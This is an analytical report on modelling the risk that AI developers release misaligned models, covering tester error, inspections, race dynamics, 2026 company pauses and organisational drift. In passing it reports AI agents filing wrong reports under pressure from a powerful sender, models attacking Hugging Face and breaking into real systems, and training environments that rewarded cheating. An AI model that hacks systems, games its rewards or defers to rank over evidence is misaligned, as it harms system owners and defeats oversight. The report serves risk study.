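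Power over these reviewers therefore lowered c, the chance of examining the relevant evidence, but barely changed r. If human testers respond the same way, they could say in a survey that they feel free to report problems and still be less likely to examine the relevant evidence. A smaller follow-up of 48 runs was designed to separate the effect of the vice-president's title from the effect of the power. Power raised the error rate by 25 percentage points and the title did not raise it, but with so few runs the result could be due to chance.

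An analyst probably couldn't use data on human error to fill in a risk model for AI testers. The anaesthesia study attributed much of its risk to fatigue and poor supervision of trainees. An AI agent doesn't get tired, but a sentence in its instructions can change its behaviour considerably. Error rates also differ widely between models. The share of contracts sent to the wrong reviewer ranged from 17% with one model to 92% with another, and no model was safest in all five workplaces that Ma and colleagues tested. A company that replaces the model behind its testers may have to estimate c, s and r again.

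Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may find little more than one does. A tester closely related to the model under test may miss exactly the behaviour the company needs to find.

AI testers are in one respect easier to study than people, because researchers can give the same agent the same evidence hundreds of times and change only the deadline or the sender's rank. When Ma and colleagues added an independent check of the evidence before reviewers could file a report, none of 20 new runs blamed the supplier. They tested this check with only one model, but a developer could run the same kind of trial on its own AI testers before relying on them.

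## Can a model represent the incentive to release?

In the worked model, a strong release incentive raises the chance of an override from 5% to 25%. Both numbers are inputs, so the model can't explain why executives would override more warnings or predict what they would do under a new rule. SAM has a similar limitation. In *Managing Failure Risks*, Paté-Cornell (2020) counts setting incentives as a management decision and names inappropriate incentives, along with negligence and poor information, as a main cause of operators' errors. Her examples are the destruction of the oil platforms Piper Alpha in 1988 and Deepwater Horizon in 2010. SAM's rational truck driver weighs the time saved against the risk of a penalty, but the analyst takes the penalty as given, and nobody in the model reacts to what the driver does.

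A pattern measured under one policy may not hold after the policy changes, because people adjust. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. Suppose testers whose work nobody audits shorten 70% of their evaluations when the schedule is tight. Once the company starts auditing, the 70% may no longer apply, because testers have a new reason to finish. To predict how people will adjust, an analyst has to represent what they stand to gain.

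### Paying and inspecting the people who do the work

Garber and Paté-Cornell (2012), in *Shortcuts in Complex Engineering Systems*, used a principal-agent model to represent the incentive to take shortcuts. The principal, such as a company, sets the terms of the work, and the agent, such as an engineer, then decides how to do it. The principal can't watch everything the agent does. Garber and Paté-Cornell found that illicit shortcuts depend closely on the agent's incentives and on how hard the agent is willing to work from the beginning to stay on schedule. A PRA estimates the risk that the shortcuts make the system fail. The principal can then choose the payments, penalties and inspections that give the best overall result, counting both the work done and the failures.

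A simpler rule shows how inspections deter shortcuts. A worker who has fallen behind gains B by cutting a corner and finishing on time. If an inspector catches the shortcut, the worker loses that gain and also pays a penalty P. With an inspection probability of i, the shortcut is worth on average

(1 − i) × B − i × P,

which is positive whenever i is below B/(B + P). If B is 1 and P is 3, the company has to inspect 25% of the work to deter a worker who cares only about the average result. A worker who dislikes gambling would stop at a lower rate.

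Inspections can also keep testers from falling behind. Suppose safety testers who take it easy at the start fall behind on 60% of evaluations, and those who work hard from the first day fall behind on 20%. They count the extra effort as a loss of 0.2, on the same scale as B. Without inspections, they have no reason to make that effort, because they can cut an evaluation short whenever they fall behind. Once the chance of inspection reaches 12.5%, shortcuts lose enough value that testers do better by working hard from the start so that they need fewer of them. The next table shows the worked model with the resulting shortcuts and a weak release incentive, assuming that testers redo any evaluation that an inspector finds was cut short.

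| Chance of inspection | Evaluations that fall behind | Evaluations testers cut short | Chance of a misaligned release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 60% | 60% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 2.9% |
| 30% | 20% | None | 2.4% |

If the shortcut rate stayed at 60%, inspecting a fifth of the evaluations would lower the risk only to 3.8%. Most of the benefit comes from testers changing how they work before any inspector arrives. The drawback of the last step is that the fifth of the company's evaluations that fall behind now finish late.

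These thresholds depend on how much a worker can lose. Garber and Paté-Cornell analyse an agent with limited liability, whose penalty can't exceed some maximum. If the most a tester can lose is 1 instead of 3, the company has to inspect 25% of evaluations to induce early effort and 50% to stop shortcuts altogether. It would have to double those rates if inspectors recognised only half of the shortcuts they inspected. Even half may be optimistic for AI testing, where it can take an expert to tell a lazy evaluation from a sensible decision to drop a useless test. Heavy penalties could also lead testers to hide their shortcuts, including the ones their managers most need to know about.

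A company can get more from a limited inspection budget by choosing when to inspect. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023), an agent works on a long project that ends in a breakthrough or a breakdown, and the principal fires the agent if an inspection reveals shirking. Random inspections are best when the agent's work mainly delays breakdowns, and regular inspections are best when it mainly speeds up breakthroughs. Safety testing seems closer to preventing breakdowns, which would favour surprise audits over a review at a fixed point before each launch. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan) studies how a principal can combine payments with a limited number of random inspections across several agents. A regulator overseeing several companies is in roughly this position.

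### What a warning costs to ignore

Executives who have read a bad test result face a similar calculation. Call the gain from releasing now instead of delaying G, and the loss if the model causes an incident that the company has to pay for L. Executives who care only about the average result override the warning when

G > (chance that the warning is right) × (chance of such an incident if it is) × L.

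At the false alarm rate assumed earlier, 74 of 164 warnings are right, or 45%. If a misaligned model causes a costly incident one time in five, the expected loss from overriding a warning is 9% of L. Executives would then hold the model back only if L were more than 11 times the gain from releasing it. If testers mistakenly flagged 1% of sound models instead of 10%, 89% of warnings would be right, and the threshold would fall to less than 6 times the gain. Better tests could therefore reduce overrides even if the executives' pay and the company's competitors stayed the same.

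The loss can be very large, as when Volkswagen's falsified diesel emissions tests cost it more than 31 billion euros in fines and other expenses. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, and a catastrophe could harm people who never dealt with it, so L leaves out much of the damage. The people who decide whether to release may also have less to lose than the company. An executive with shares to sell next year could gain from a launch and leave before an incident. Cotra (2026) makes a similar point about employees generally in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She expects outside scientists to trade safety against speed differently from employees, because they too would suffer from a loss of control over AI but stand to gain much less from going faster.

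Safeguards that act after release lower the expected loss from a misaligned model, which weakens the deterrent against releasing one. *On Safeguards and Incentives* (Bourlès, Henriet and Sinclair-Desgagné) models a principal who buys protection that makes a failure less likely to become a disaster, and an agent whose effort makes the failure itself less likely. More protection leads to less effort, but it can still reduce harm overall. For example, if monitoring stopped 80% of misaligned releases from causing harm, and people took less care as a result, so that such releases rose from 3.0% to 4.4% of candidates, harmful releases would still fall from 3.0% to 0.9% of candidates. The trade-off can also disappear when the law sets a minimum level of protection and the principal is at that minimum, because the agent's effort can then rise without the principal cutting protection.

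### Racing against other companies

G depends partly on what competitors do. A month's delay may matter little if nobody else is close and a great deal if a rival is about to launch. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a standard model of this, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins, and 1 if losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

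When nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, say 0.01, raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team also makes a disaster 0.01 more likely in the event that it wins, which costs it 0.01/n on average. At equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choice, these balance:

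s = µ/(e × n),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. More teams make each one less careful because a team that will probably lose anyway has less reason to worry about what happens if it wins.

The next table applies the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for each case, with µ at 2 and e at 1.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster, 2 teams | Chance of disaster, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
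| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners will help them win. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead. However, public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and teams differ little in capability. More teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%, because the strongest of five teams is less likely to be weak than the stronger of two.

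The results depend heavily on e. Halving it lowers the risk for five uninformed teams from 60% to 20%. Limited liability could push e close to 1 for companies, because an owner whose company would go bankrupt by losing the race would lose no more money in a disaster. Without this effect, e would presumably be low, since a disaster would be worse for a company than second place.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies the result about information by finding that public information is more dangerous than private only if the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead makes victory much more likely. Teams that learn one another's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut corners if they find they are close. Armstrong and colleagues assume the extreme case, in which the highest score always wins. The actual race is probably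 less decisive, because customers of AI companies can switch to a later and better model. In Gan's model of three competing companies, making the contest half as sensitive to arrival dates lowers the share of computing power each company devotes to capability research from 50% to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

Another reason for doubt is that Armstrong's teams choose only once. Companies that can watch one another over time may slow down because they expect others to respond, which is why Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk prefer to stop if and only if their rivals do. When they can't see clearly whether a rival has stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give up. A law that made companies reveal their strongest internal models therefore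 may or may not increase the danger, depending on how decisive the race is and how well companies can respond to what they learn.

Carelessness can also hurt a company in a race. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a company that ignores precautions may be found out, after which nobody adopts its product. Suppose such a company works 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival and wins 60% of the market instead of half. If the only drawback of precautions is the time they take, ignoring them stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure exceeds one in six. Exposure acts like the inspections in the earlier rule, except that customers impose the penalty.

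Experiments provide a little evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played in pairs. In each round they chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which paid more right away but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. People's general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either.

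In an exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest version. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks, though this result depended on how the researchers set up the statistics. If executives behave the same way, a rival's hasty launch could increase overrides even when the official penalties are severe. But the players risked small payoffs of their own, and none had a safety team, a board or a legal department.

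None of these race models includes the possibility that a developer misses a safety problem. Armstrong's teams choose exactly how safe their AI will be, whereas a real developer may believe it has chosen a high s and be wrong. An analyst could use a race model to estimate how much a company will test and how strongly it will resist a warning, then use the worked model to convert those estimates into a probability that it releases a misaligned model.

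### Pauses, pledges and the cost of stopping

Competition has had some effect on the rules that companies write for themselves. OpenAI's rules allow it to relax its safeguards in response to a rival, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if it couldn't make its models safe enough.

Later that year, both companies paused anyway. In August, after its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and that higher security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".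 New monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

Anthropic slowed down even before its own incidents became public. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had been producing simulated tasks for reinforcement learning, called environments, faster than its systems could vet them, and some rewarded cheating. In April it froze changes to these environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments for repair. The same month, it began a security drive that moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. It also paused the riskier environments for several weeks after its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity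 tests.

These are substantial counterexamples to the idea that an AI company will always choose speed. They also suggest that the text of a framework is a poor measure of the incentive to release. Anthropic paused even though it had withdrawn its promise to do so. OpenAI still had a commitment to stop development if a model reached its Critical level, and it slowed down when early evidence in August suggested that Astra might have reached that level.

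Still, slowing down in these cases may have served the companies' commercial interests. An agent that breaks into other people's computers is a bad product and a legal risk. After incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, American lawmakers stepped up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). A flaw that customers couldn't see and that would take a year to fix would be a harder test of the companies' willingness to slow down. The pauses were also short compared with the optimal delays in the race models. In Gan's model, the companies would jointly do best by adding 51 months to an 18-month race.

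The pauses are weaker evidence about overrides because most of them affected training, before anyone had to decide on a release. OpenAI's handling of Astra came closer to a release decision. A White House official told reporters that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the model's release (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

In Anthropic's incidents, the company seems more likely to have missed the misalignment than to have overridden warnings about it. Anthropic wrote afterwards that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company suspects that flawed training environments contributed. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible, and the model went on to attack simulated computer systems to succeed at its tasks. Anthropic's released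 models didn't misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. This supports the idea that bad environments contribute to misalignment, but it doesn't establish that haste made the environments bad. Human reviewers had also dismissed some flagged environments as false alarms, which left flaws in training for longer. If commercial pressure played a part, it may have done so mainly by making misalignment more likely, rather than by influencing any executive's decision to release.

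Company leaders' public support for a coordinated slowdown is similarly ambiguous. Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of several AI companies endorsed the idea in September 2026, and that critics think government intervention could mainly protect established firms. Both a company trapped in a race and a market leader worried about new competitors would want rules that bind everyone.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company still gains just as much by going faster. With no penalty, the threshold in the inspection rule rises to 100%, so an auditor would have to check everything to deter a shortcut. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026),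 Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour on their own, and that companies must also be required to fix what testers find. Bad publicity could serve as a penalty, but only if auditors may publish their findings.

Even an accord that made companies spend more on safety could have less effect than it seems. When Gan's three companies have to devote 25% of their computing power to safety, they offset part of the benefit by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves no computing power for customers.

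### Measurements and games

An incentive can enter the worked model as a measured input if the policy being studied would not change its value. A company knows when its executives' shares vest, what its bonuses reward, which launch dates it has promised customers, how many evaluations it audits and how much its monitoring costs. It could also count its overrides and use the rate to forecast next year's risk, if its rules and competitors stay about the same.

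A company can't estimate the cost of delaying a release from its accounts alone, because that cost depends partly on how rivals respond. Suppose that holding a model back for two weeks would lose $50 million in sales, plus another $500 million if a rival launched first. If the rival has a 10% chance of doing so, the expected cost of the delay is $100 million. By the rule above, executives would withhold the model if an incident would cost more than about $1.1 billion. But suppose the rival learns of the delay and hurries, raising its chance to 50%. The expected cost is then $300 million, and executives would withhold the model only if an incident would cost more than about $3.3 billion. The company can get the $50 million, and perhaps the $500 million, from its accounts, but the 50% depends on what the rival wants and can see. Estimating it requires a game-theoretic model, in which each company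 anticipates the others' choices when making its own. So does predicting the effect of a new audit rule on testers, a disclosure law or a pause by one company.

A game may not give a single answer either. Fudenberg and Koh find that at middle levels of risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria, because companies race if they expect others to race and hold back if they expect others to hold back. If racing puts the worked model's developer under both pressures and restraint removes them, its chance of a misaligned release is 5.6% under racing and 3.0% under restraint. An analyst who thought racing 70% likely could report an average of 4.8%, but neither equilibrium has that risk. The average would also hide that a believable agreement between the companies could lower the risk to 3.0% without changing anyone's pay, penalties or technology.

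## Does a chain from managers to errors leave out feedback and drift?

The models described so far take a company's deadlines, staffing and incentives as given for each release decision. But the result of one release can change how managers prepare for the next. If nothing goes wrong, they may conclude that the tests were longer than necessary. Critics of probabilistic risk analysis argue that a chain from managers to frontline errors leaves out this kind of feedback, which they say causes many of the worst accidents.

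### Bhopal and the limits of event chains

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, makes this case in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), which treats safety as a problem of control. Each level of a system, from the legislature down to the machine operator, limits what the level below may do and needs feedback about whether those limits are working. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate, even if no component breaks and everyone does their job as they understand it.

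One of her main examples is the Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak in 1984 killed at least 2,000 people. The company and the Indian government both blamed a worker who washed out pipes when a safety disk was missing. An analyst could draw a chain of events from there, in which water leaks into a tank, the tank overheats and gas escapes. But the plant had been losing money for years. Managers had halved the maintenance and operating staff and cut the post of the supervisor who should have overseen the washing. They had turned off the refrigeration meant to keep the chemical below 5°C, and when the chemical warmed to nearly 20°C, they raised the alarm's threshold from 11°C to 20°C. The equipment for neutralising, burning or dousing escaping gas was out of service or too weak.

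Leveson argues that these safeguards failed together because the same financial pressure had weakened them all. An analyst who multiplied their failure probabilities would have dismissed the accident as a freak coincidence.

This objection is stronger against a simple fault tree than against SAM or WPAM, which can represent one management decision that weakens several safeguards, as with the two pumps that shared a maintenance crew. Leveson, Barrett and colleagues (2005) were not convinced by this work. In *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture*, they say that Paté-Cornell and Apostolakis tried to include management, but that their methods still rest on chains of events and can't handle the complexities of an organisation's safety culture.

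SAM answers some of Leveson's other points less well. The analyst chooses where the chain begins, and that choice affects the remedy. A chain that starts with the worker at Bhopal suggests better training, while one that starts with the plant's losses suggests that someone outside the plant should have had the power to close it.

An analyst also can't assign a probability to a flaw nobody has thought of. In one Air Force system, engineers installed a backup relief valve in case the main one failed, and a risk assessment correctly found that both were unlikely to fail at once. But the indicator light for the main valve showed only that the valve had received power, not that it had opened. One day the main valve stayed shut, the operator trusted the light and left the backup closed, and the system exploded. An AI developer's dashboard would have a similar flaw if it showed that a safety test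 had run but not whether the test could reveal anything.

Leveson's most serious objection, which follows the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, is that organisations under pressure to save money tend to become more dangerous over time, through decisions that each look reasonable to the people making them. She sometimes goes further and says that if one event had not set off the accident, another would have. That seems too strong, since Bhopal had a similar leak the year before without a catastrophe. Neglect makes a disaster more likely without making it certain, so its effect can still be described as a change in probability.

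### Warnings that became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to accept the fault that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. On earlier flights, engineers had found erosion in the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. Nobody kept this from senior managers. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains that the evidence looked less alarming at the time than it did afterwards. After a flight with erosion came one with less or none, which suggested that engineers had fixed the problem. Some incidents were worse than any before them, but happened in such unusual circumstances that a repeat seemed unlikely. Eventually erosion became so frequent that engineers took it as a sign the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance.

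The staff mostly followed the rules, which added to their confidence. Before each launch, NASA held a four-level review that was open and deliberately adversarial. But the upper levels depended on the project's own engineers for their information, so reviewers endorsed the engineers' conclusion instead of testing it. NASA stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but the schedule kept it from stopping them for a thorough study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

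On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the booster contractor argued against flying because the forecast was below freezing. Managers overruled them. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, the burden of proof had by then reversed, and engineers had to prove the launch unsafe to stop it.

That last decision looks like an override. The years before it don't fit either a miss or an override very well, because the staff had found the problem but stopped thinking of it as dangerous. In the worked model, that shift in judgement would lower s, the chance that evaluators recognise a problem in evidence they have read, even though nobody has shortened a test or hidden a result. Penalties would do little to prevent it, because the inspection rule deters people who know they are taking a shortcut, and these people believed they were doing their jobs properly.

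Some of their reasoning was sound, because safe flights are evidence of safety, but the shuttle's 24 flights without a loss before Challenger were limited evidence. If the true risk had been 1 in 25 per flight, the shuttle would still have had a 38% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss. The earlier launches had also taken place in warmer weather, so they were less informative about the risk of a cold launch. An AI developer faces a similar problem when its older models behaved oddly without doing harm and its new model is more capable than any of them.

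NASA's standards changed even less before the loss of Columbia in 2003. The shuttle's designers had expected some damage to the heat shield (the subject of Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck's risk analysis), so NASA treated foam hits as a maintenance issue from the first flight. Vaughan found no series of memos raising concerns about foam like the one about the O-rings. Days after the accident, the shuttle program's manager held up a large piece of foam and told reporters, "We were comfortable with it." NASA had hired more safety staff after Challenger but cut them as its budget shrank and successful flights accumulated.

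### Ten quiet releases

A small extension of the worked model shows how drift could happen at an AI developer. If managers cut the testing time for the next model by 10% after each release without trouble, then after ten such releases about 35% (0.9^10) of the original time is left.

A failure might make the managers stop, but one may not happen. At a constant risk of 3% per candidate, as in the worked model without pressure, there is a 74% chance that none of ten candidates leads to a misaligned release. If only half of misaligned releases caused visible trouble, there would be an 86% chance that managers saw nothing wrong over those ten candidates.

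Shorter tests find less, so the risk would rise as testing time fell rather than stay constant. The next table uses the invented curve from the discussion of test time, with the same rates of misalignment and overrides. The company starts with four weeks of testing.

| Quiet releases so far | Weeks of testing | Detection probability | Chance of a misaligned release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 84% | 2.0% |
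| 3 | 2.9 | 78% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 2.1 | 69% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 56% | 4.7% |

No single cut adds more than about a third of a percentage point, so a manager could defend each one.

This drift would be hard to detect from the company's release record. A company that drifts in this way has a 73% chance of getting through ten candidates without a misaligned release, compared with 82% for one that always tests for four weeks. An outsider who at first thought the two equally likely, and then saw ten clean releases, should raise the probability of the careful company only from 50% to 53%. But a cut would be visible in the log of testing hours by the second release.

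Failures would not correct the problem very well either. If every misaligned release were discovered and frightened managers into restoring the full four weeks of testing, but the cuts then began again, the long-run risk would average 5.2% per candidate. That is more than two and a half times the risk with steady testing, because a failure would occur only about once in 19 candidates and the tests would be short for much of that time. A fixed minimum of two weeks would keep the risk from exceeding 3.6%.

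### Looking for unsafe decisions

Leveson's alternative to a fault tree is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which gives no probabilities. The analyst draws a diagram of who controls whom, showing the instructions going down and the feedback coming back, then asks how each instruction could be unsafe. Leveson lists four ways, and the next table applies them to an order to withhold an AI model.

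| How the order could go wrong | Example at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it, or nobody follows it | Executives read a summary that omits the worrying transcripts |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | Executives keep withholding sound models, and staff stop taking warnings seriously |
| It comes at the wrong time | The order arrives after employees have used the model for a month |
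| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The hold ends when a retrained model passes the one test it had failed |

In a second step, the analyst looks for causes throughout the loop, such as missing feedback, a mistaken understanding of the situation, or two people who each think the other is in charge.

Most uses of STPA concern machines, but a group at MIT applied it to an independent safety authority that NASA set up after the Columbia accident. The group found, for instance, that an official who rules on exceptions to safety requirements might approve a dangerous one, or might take so long that engineers begin to work around the office. In another case, NASA was moving safety work from one office to another without saying clearly which would do what, so each might leave a task to the other.

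The MIT group identified about 250 risks, including all of the roughly 100 listed by NASA's own team, which relied on interviews and meetings with experts. The comparison favours STPA less than it seems to, because the MIT group included more of the system, such as Congress and the White House, and Leveson acknowledges that NASA's team may have considered some of the other risks and discarded them.

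A manager also can't deal with 250 risks at once. The MIT group sorted its risks into those that needed immediate attention, those that could wait and those that routine inspections could handle. Such sorting depends partly on judging how likely and how harmful each risk is, even if nobody writes down a number.

STPA would be most useful to an AI developer before anyone assigns probabilities. The last two rows of the table describe routes to a misaligned deployment that the worked model's basic formula leaves out. But the developer can't use STPA to work out whether its money would be better spent on another tester or on a longer evaluation.

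### Loops and delays

System dynamics, which Jay Forrester developed at MIT in the 1950s, simulates feedback directly. It represents a system as stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down, and flows, which change them. Leveson and colleagues illustrate it with news spreading through 100 people. The number who learn it each month is

(people who know) × (people who don't know) / 100.

When one person knows, about one more learns the news in the next month. When 50 know, the rate is 25 a month. Growth speeds up because each new person can tell others (a reinforcing loop), then slows as fewer people are left to tell (a balancing loop).

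The group's model of the shuttle program combines nine smaller models of subjects such as launch rate, safety staff and the shuttle's age. Successful launches raise senior managers' expectations, which increases the pressure to launch more often. Success also makes the shuttle seem safe, so managers give safety work a lower priority, and risk rises along with confidence. In the simulation, an accident makes safety the main concern for a while, but performance takes priority again once the shuttle resumes flying.

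Leveson and colleagues then changed parts of the model. When NASA fixed only the immediate fault after each accident, such as the O-ring design, risk rose quickly. An independent safety authority lowered the risk but did not stop it from rising over time. Contracting out more work had little effect on risk until NASA could no longer oversee its contractors. Risk then rose steeply, so an analyst who had measured only the effect of a small increase in contracting would have missed the danger of a large one.

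These results reflect the model's assumptions more than what would happen at NASA. Leveson and colleagues state that they were not calculating the likelihood of an accident, and the risk on their charts has no units. They checked the model by asking experts to review it and by seeing whether its output looked reasonable. In the model, the independent authority lowered the risk because they assumed it would bring in respected senior staff, give them more power and let people report problems without fear. They found NASA's lines of authority too confused to model usefully, so they concentrated on its behaviour over time.

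Delays can make a balancing loop useless. Leveson describes two feedback loops involving the painkiller Vioxx. Sales paid for marketing, which led to more sales, while reports of side effects discouraged doctors from prescribing it. The first loop was much faster, and doctors had written millions of prescriptions before the first severe side effects came to light. According to trial results reported in March 2000, the drug doubled the risk of cardiovascular problems compared with an older painkiller, but its maker, Merck, did not withdraw it until September 2004. An AI model could gain users and revenue within weeks, while a subtle form of misalignment might take much longer to notice.

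Karen Marais worked with Leveson on patterns of feedback that recur across accidents. Time horizons matter for these patterns because safety work delays launches now and prevents accidents later, so a manager whose bonus depends on this year's launches will mostly see the delay.

Even a patient manager may not always choose safety. With the invented test curve, extending a one-week evaluation to two weeks lowers the chance of a misaligned release from 5.7% to 3.6%. If the manager counts only lost time, the extra week saves time on average when a failure would delay the company by more than 47 weeks. NASA grounded the shuttle for over two years after each accident, so it would have gained time by testing longer. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 lasted two weeks. If a failure caused a delay that short, a company that cared only about speed would lose time by testing longer, however far ahead it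 looked.

### Can risk analysis include the loops?

Defenders of PRA can reply that a company could repeat the calculation before each release, using its current testing hours, backlog and rate of overrides. It could also model the feedback itself. The example of the ten releases uses the same formula as the worked model but adds an arrow from the outcome of each release to the length of the next evaluation. Because this arrow runs forward in time, the loop becomes an ordinary chain that repeats.

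Zahra Mohaghegh, Reza Kazemi and Ali Mosleh went further in *Incorporating organizational factors into Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) of complex socio-technical systems* (2009) by joining system dynamics to Bayesian networks, fault trees and event sequence diagrams, which are similar to event trees. Their example is airline maintenance. At an AI developer, the system dynamics part could simulate how launches, revenue and staffing affect the time for testing from month to month. A Bayesian network could use testing time and staffing to estimate the chance that testers miss something, and a fault tree could combine that chance with the chance of an override.

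A hybrid model therefore shows that a probabilistic analysis can include feedback. But it needs numbers for every loop, and in the drift example the result depends heavily on one of them. The risk after ten releases is 3.1% if managers cut testing by 5% after each quiet release instead of 10%, and 7.8% if they cut it by 20%. No developer appears to have published figures that an analyst could use to estimate the size of these cuts.

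But leaving the number out doesn't avoid the judgment. Omitting the loop amounts to setting the cut to zero, which gives 2.0%, and a diagram of loops without numbers can't show whether the result is 3.1% or 7.8%. The number is also fairly easy to learn, since a company can check its own records to see whether evaluations get shorter after a run of quiet releases.

Normalization is much harder to measure. Suppose evaluators dismiss a transcript that would have alarmed them two years earlier. The number of warnings would fall, and an analyst who updated the model with the new count would conclude that the company's AI had become safer. Frequent updating would make the error worse. Vaughan suggests that organisations bring in sociologists or anthropologists to observe them and replace these observers every year before they absorb the culture. A cheaper check might be to have new reviewers classify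 old transcripts without seeing the original verdicts.

People can change a risk model's assumptions as well as its data. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that its bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, and the bank's risk staff responded by changing core assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money. If an AI developer's executives could have the estimated chance of misalignment revised whenever it threatened a launch, a hybrid model's estimates would drift as the company did.

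### Drift at AI companies

Two papers from 2026 apply this tradition to AI. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* compares AI companies with the organisations behind Challenger, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. It looks for four mechanisms:

- pressure to produce, including competition between companies
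- false assurance from past success
- divisions within the organisation that keep information from the people who need it
- the erosion of independent oversight

The Boeing case illustrates the last of these. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and the regulator's managers overruled engineers on their own staff who raised concerns. According to the paper, AI has a similar arrangement, because companies write, carry out and enforce the policies meant to restrain them. The paper concludes that AI companies show all four mechanisms at once, whereas each historical case mainly illustrates one or two.

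Kroll and colleagues draw six lessons from a wider range of disasters, including the dangers of permanent rush and of a culture that discourages bad news. They are sceptical of some popular remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate, which experiments find has limited effects when the rest of the team sees the criticism as an exercise. At Challenger, the engineers' warnings reached managers, so better reporting alone would not have stopped the launch. In the worked model's terms, raising r would have achieved little without lowering o.

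The paper supports including the organisation in an AI risk model, but it would be odd to cite it to support a model of misalignment. Kroll and colleagues reject the framing of risk as coming "from AI", and think that concern about hypothetical future systems distracts from how harm arises in real ones. In one of their examples, an algorithm used patients' past healthcare costs to estimate how ill they were, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom the health system had spent less.

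Both papers draw mainly on organisations that failed. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* chose its three main cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and it accepts that they show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. That frequency also depends on how many organisations drifted without failing. Suppose investigators find drift before each of ten disasters. Those ten would be half of all drifting organisations if there were 20, but only 1% if there were 1,000. If every organisation drifts, finding drift in a company doesn't help distinguish a dangerous company from a safe one.

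Hindsight adds to the problem, because after a disaster investigators know which anomaly to look for and can usually find people who saw it and carried on. But every NASA mission had anomalies on many parts, and most of the decisions to fly with them turned out well. Vaughan points out that an accident hides the mistakes that an organisation's reforms prevented, and that researchers know little about organisations that began to drift and then recovered. The case studies are therefore good evidence that an analyst should include an arrow from past success to present caution, but almost no evidence about how strong that effect is.

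A company may relax a safety rule because it has learned something or because it is normalizing deviance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* proposes a way to distinguish the two. If the company is learning, changes to its safety policy should follow new information about safety. If it is normalizing deviance, the changes should follow competitors' moves, and the policy should become more permissive over time.

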